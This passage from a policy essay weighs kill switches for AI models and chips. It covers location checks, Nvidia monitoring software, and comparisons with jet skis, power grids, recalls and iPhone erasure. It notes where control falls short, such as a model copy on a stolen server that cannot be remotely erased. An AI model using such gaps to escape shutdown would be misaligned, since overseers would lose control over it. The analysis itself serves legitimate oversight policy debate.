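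Foreign customers would worry even about a secure design. In the Commons debate on Sobel's clause, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Sir Iain Duncan Smith warned of similar switches in other Chinese equipment. A Norwegian buyer could reasonably have the same worry about an American chip that the US government can disable.

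Legislators in Washington have focused on checking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the House version, had earlier planned to also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can report where its chips are but cannot turn them off. The paper's low rating for location checks therefore seems slightly dated, although a smuggler would not install the software.

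### Trains, power grids and phones

Lieu argues that kill switches are ordinary, and points to those in factories, subways, power grids, jet skis and iPhones. The factory comparison works well for a model on its developer's own servers. The developer can stop the model, just as a worker can stop a dangerous machine by pressing a button. The button works because the machine is in one place and can't copy itself elsewhere.

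On a jet ski, a cord connects the rider to the kill switch, so the engine stops if the rider falls off. The closest AI equivalent is OpenAI's plan to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert. Under H.R. 9917, a model would instead keep running until somebody ordered it to stop.

Subways and power grids are better arguments for graduated measures than for a single switch. A subway operator can cut power to one section of track, though this may leave passengers stuck in a tunnel. Grid operators use thousands of breakers to isolate faults and disconnect some areas to save the rest. They try hard to avoid shutting down the whole grid, because restarting it can take days. If hospitals and banks come to depend on AI models, stopping all the models would be more like a blackout than like stopping a jet ski.

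Lieu also mentions recalls of food, toys and cars. These are closer to recalling an open-weight model, because the product has already left the company, and many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair.

The iPhone comparison is the weakest technically. When an owner marks a stolen phone for erasure, Apple's servers pass on the command, and the phone erases itself when it next connects to the internet. Reber rejected this comparison in 2025 because a phone's owner chooses to turn the feature on and controls it.

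Most AI hardware has no such connection to its maker. The main exception is Google's own AI chips, most of which are in data centres that Google runs. Nvidia's chips normally send status reports to whoever runs the data centre, and they work without contacting Nvidia. Some Nvidia software that divides a chip among several users checks for a licence and slows down without one, but customers can run AI models without that software. So if a copy of Claude were running on a stolen server, neither Anthropic nor Nvidia could erase it remotely, as an owner can erase an iPhone.
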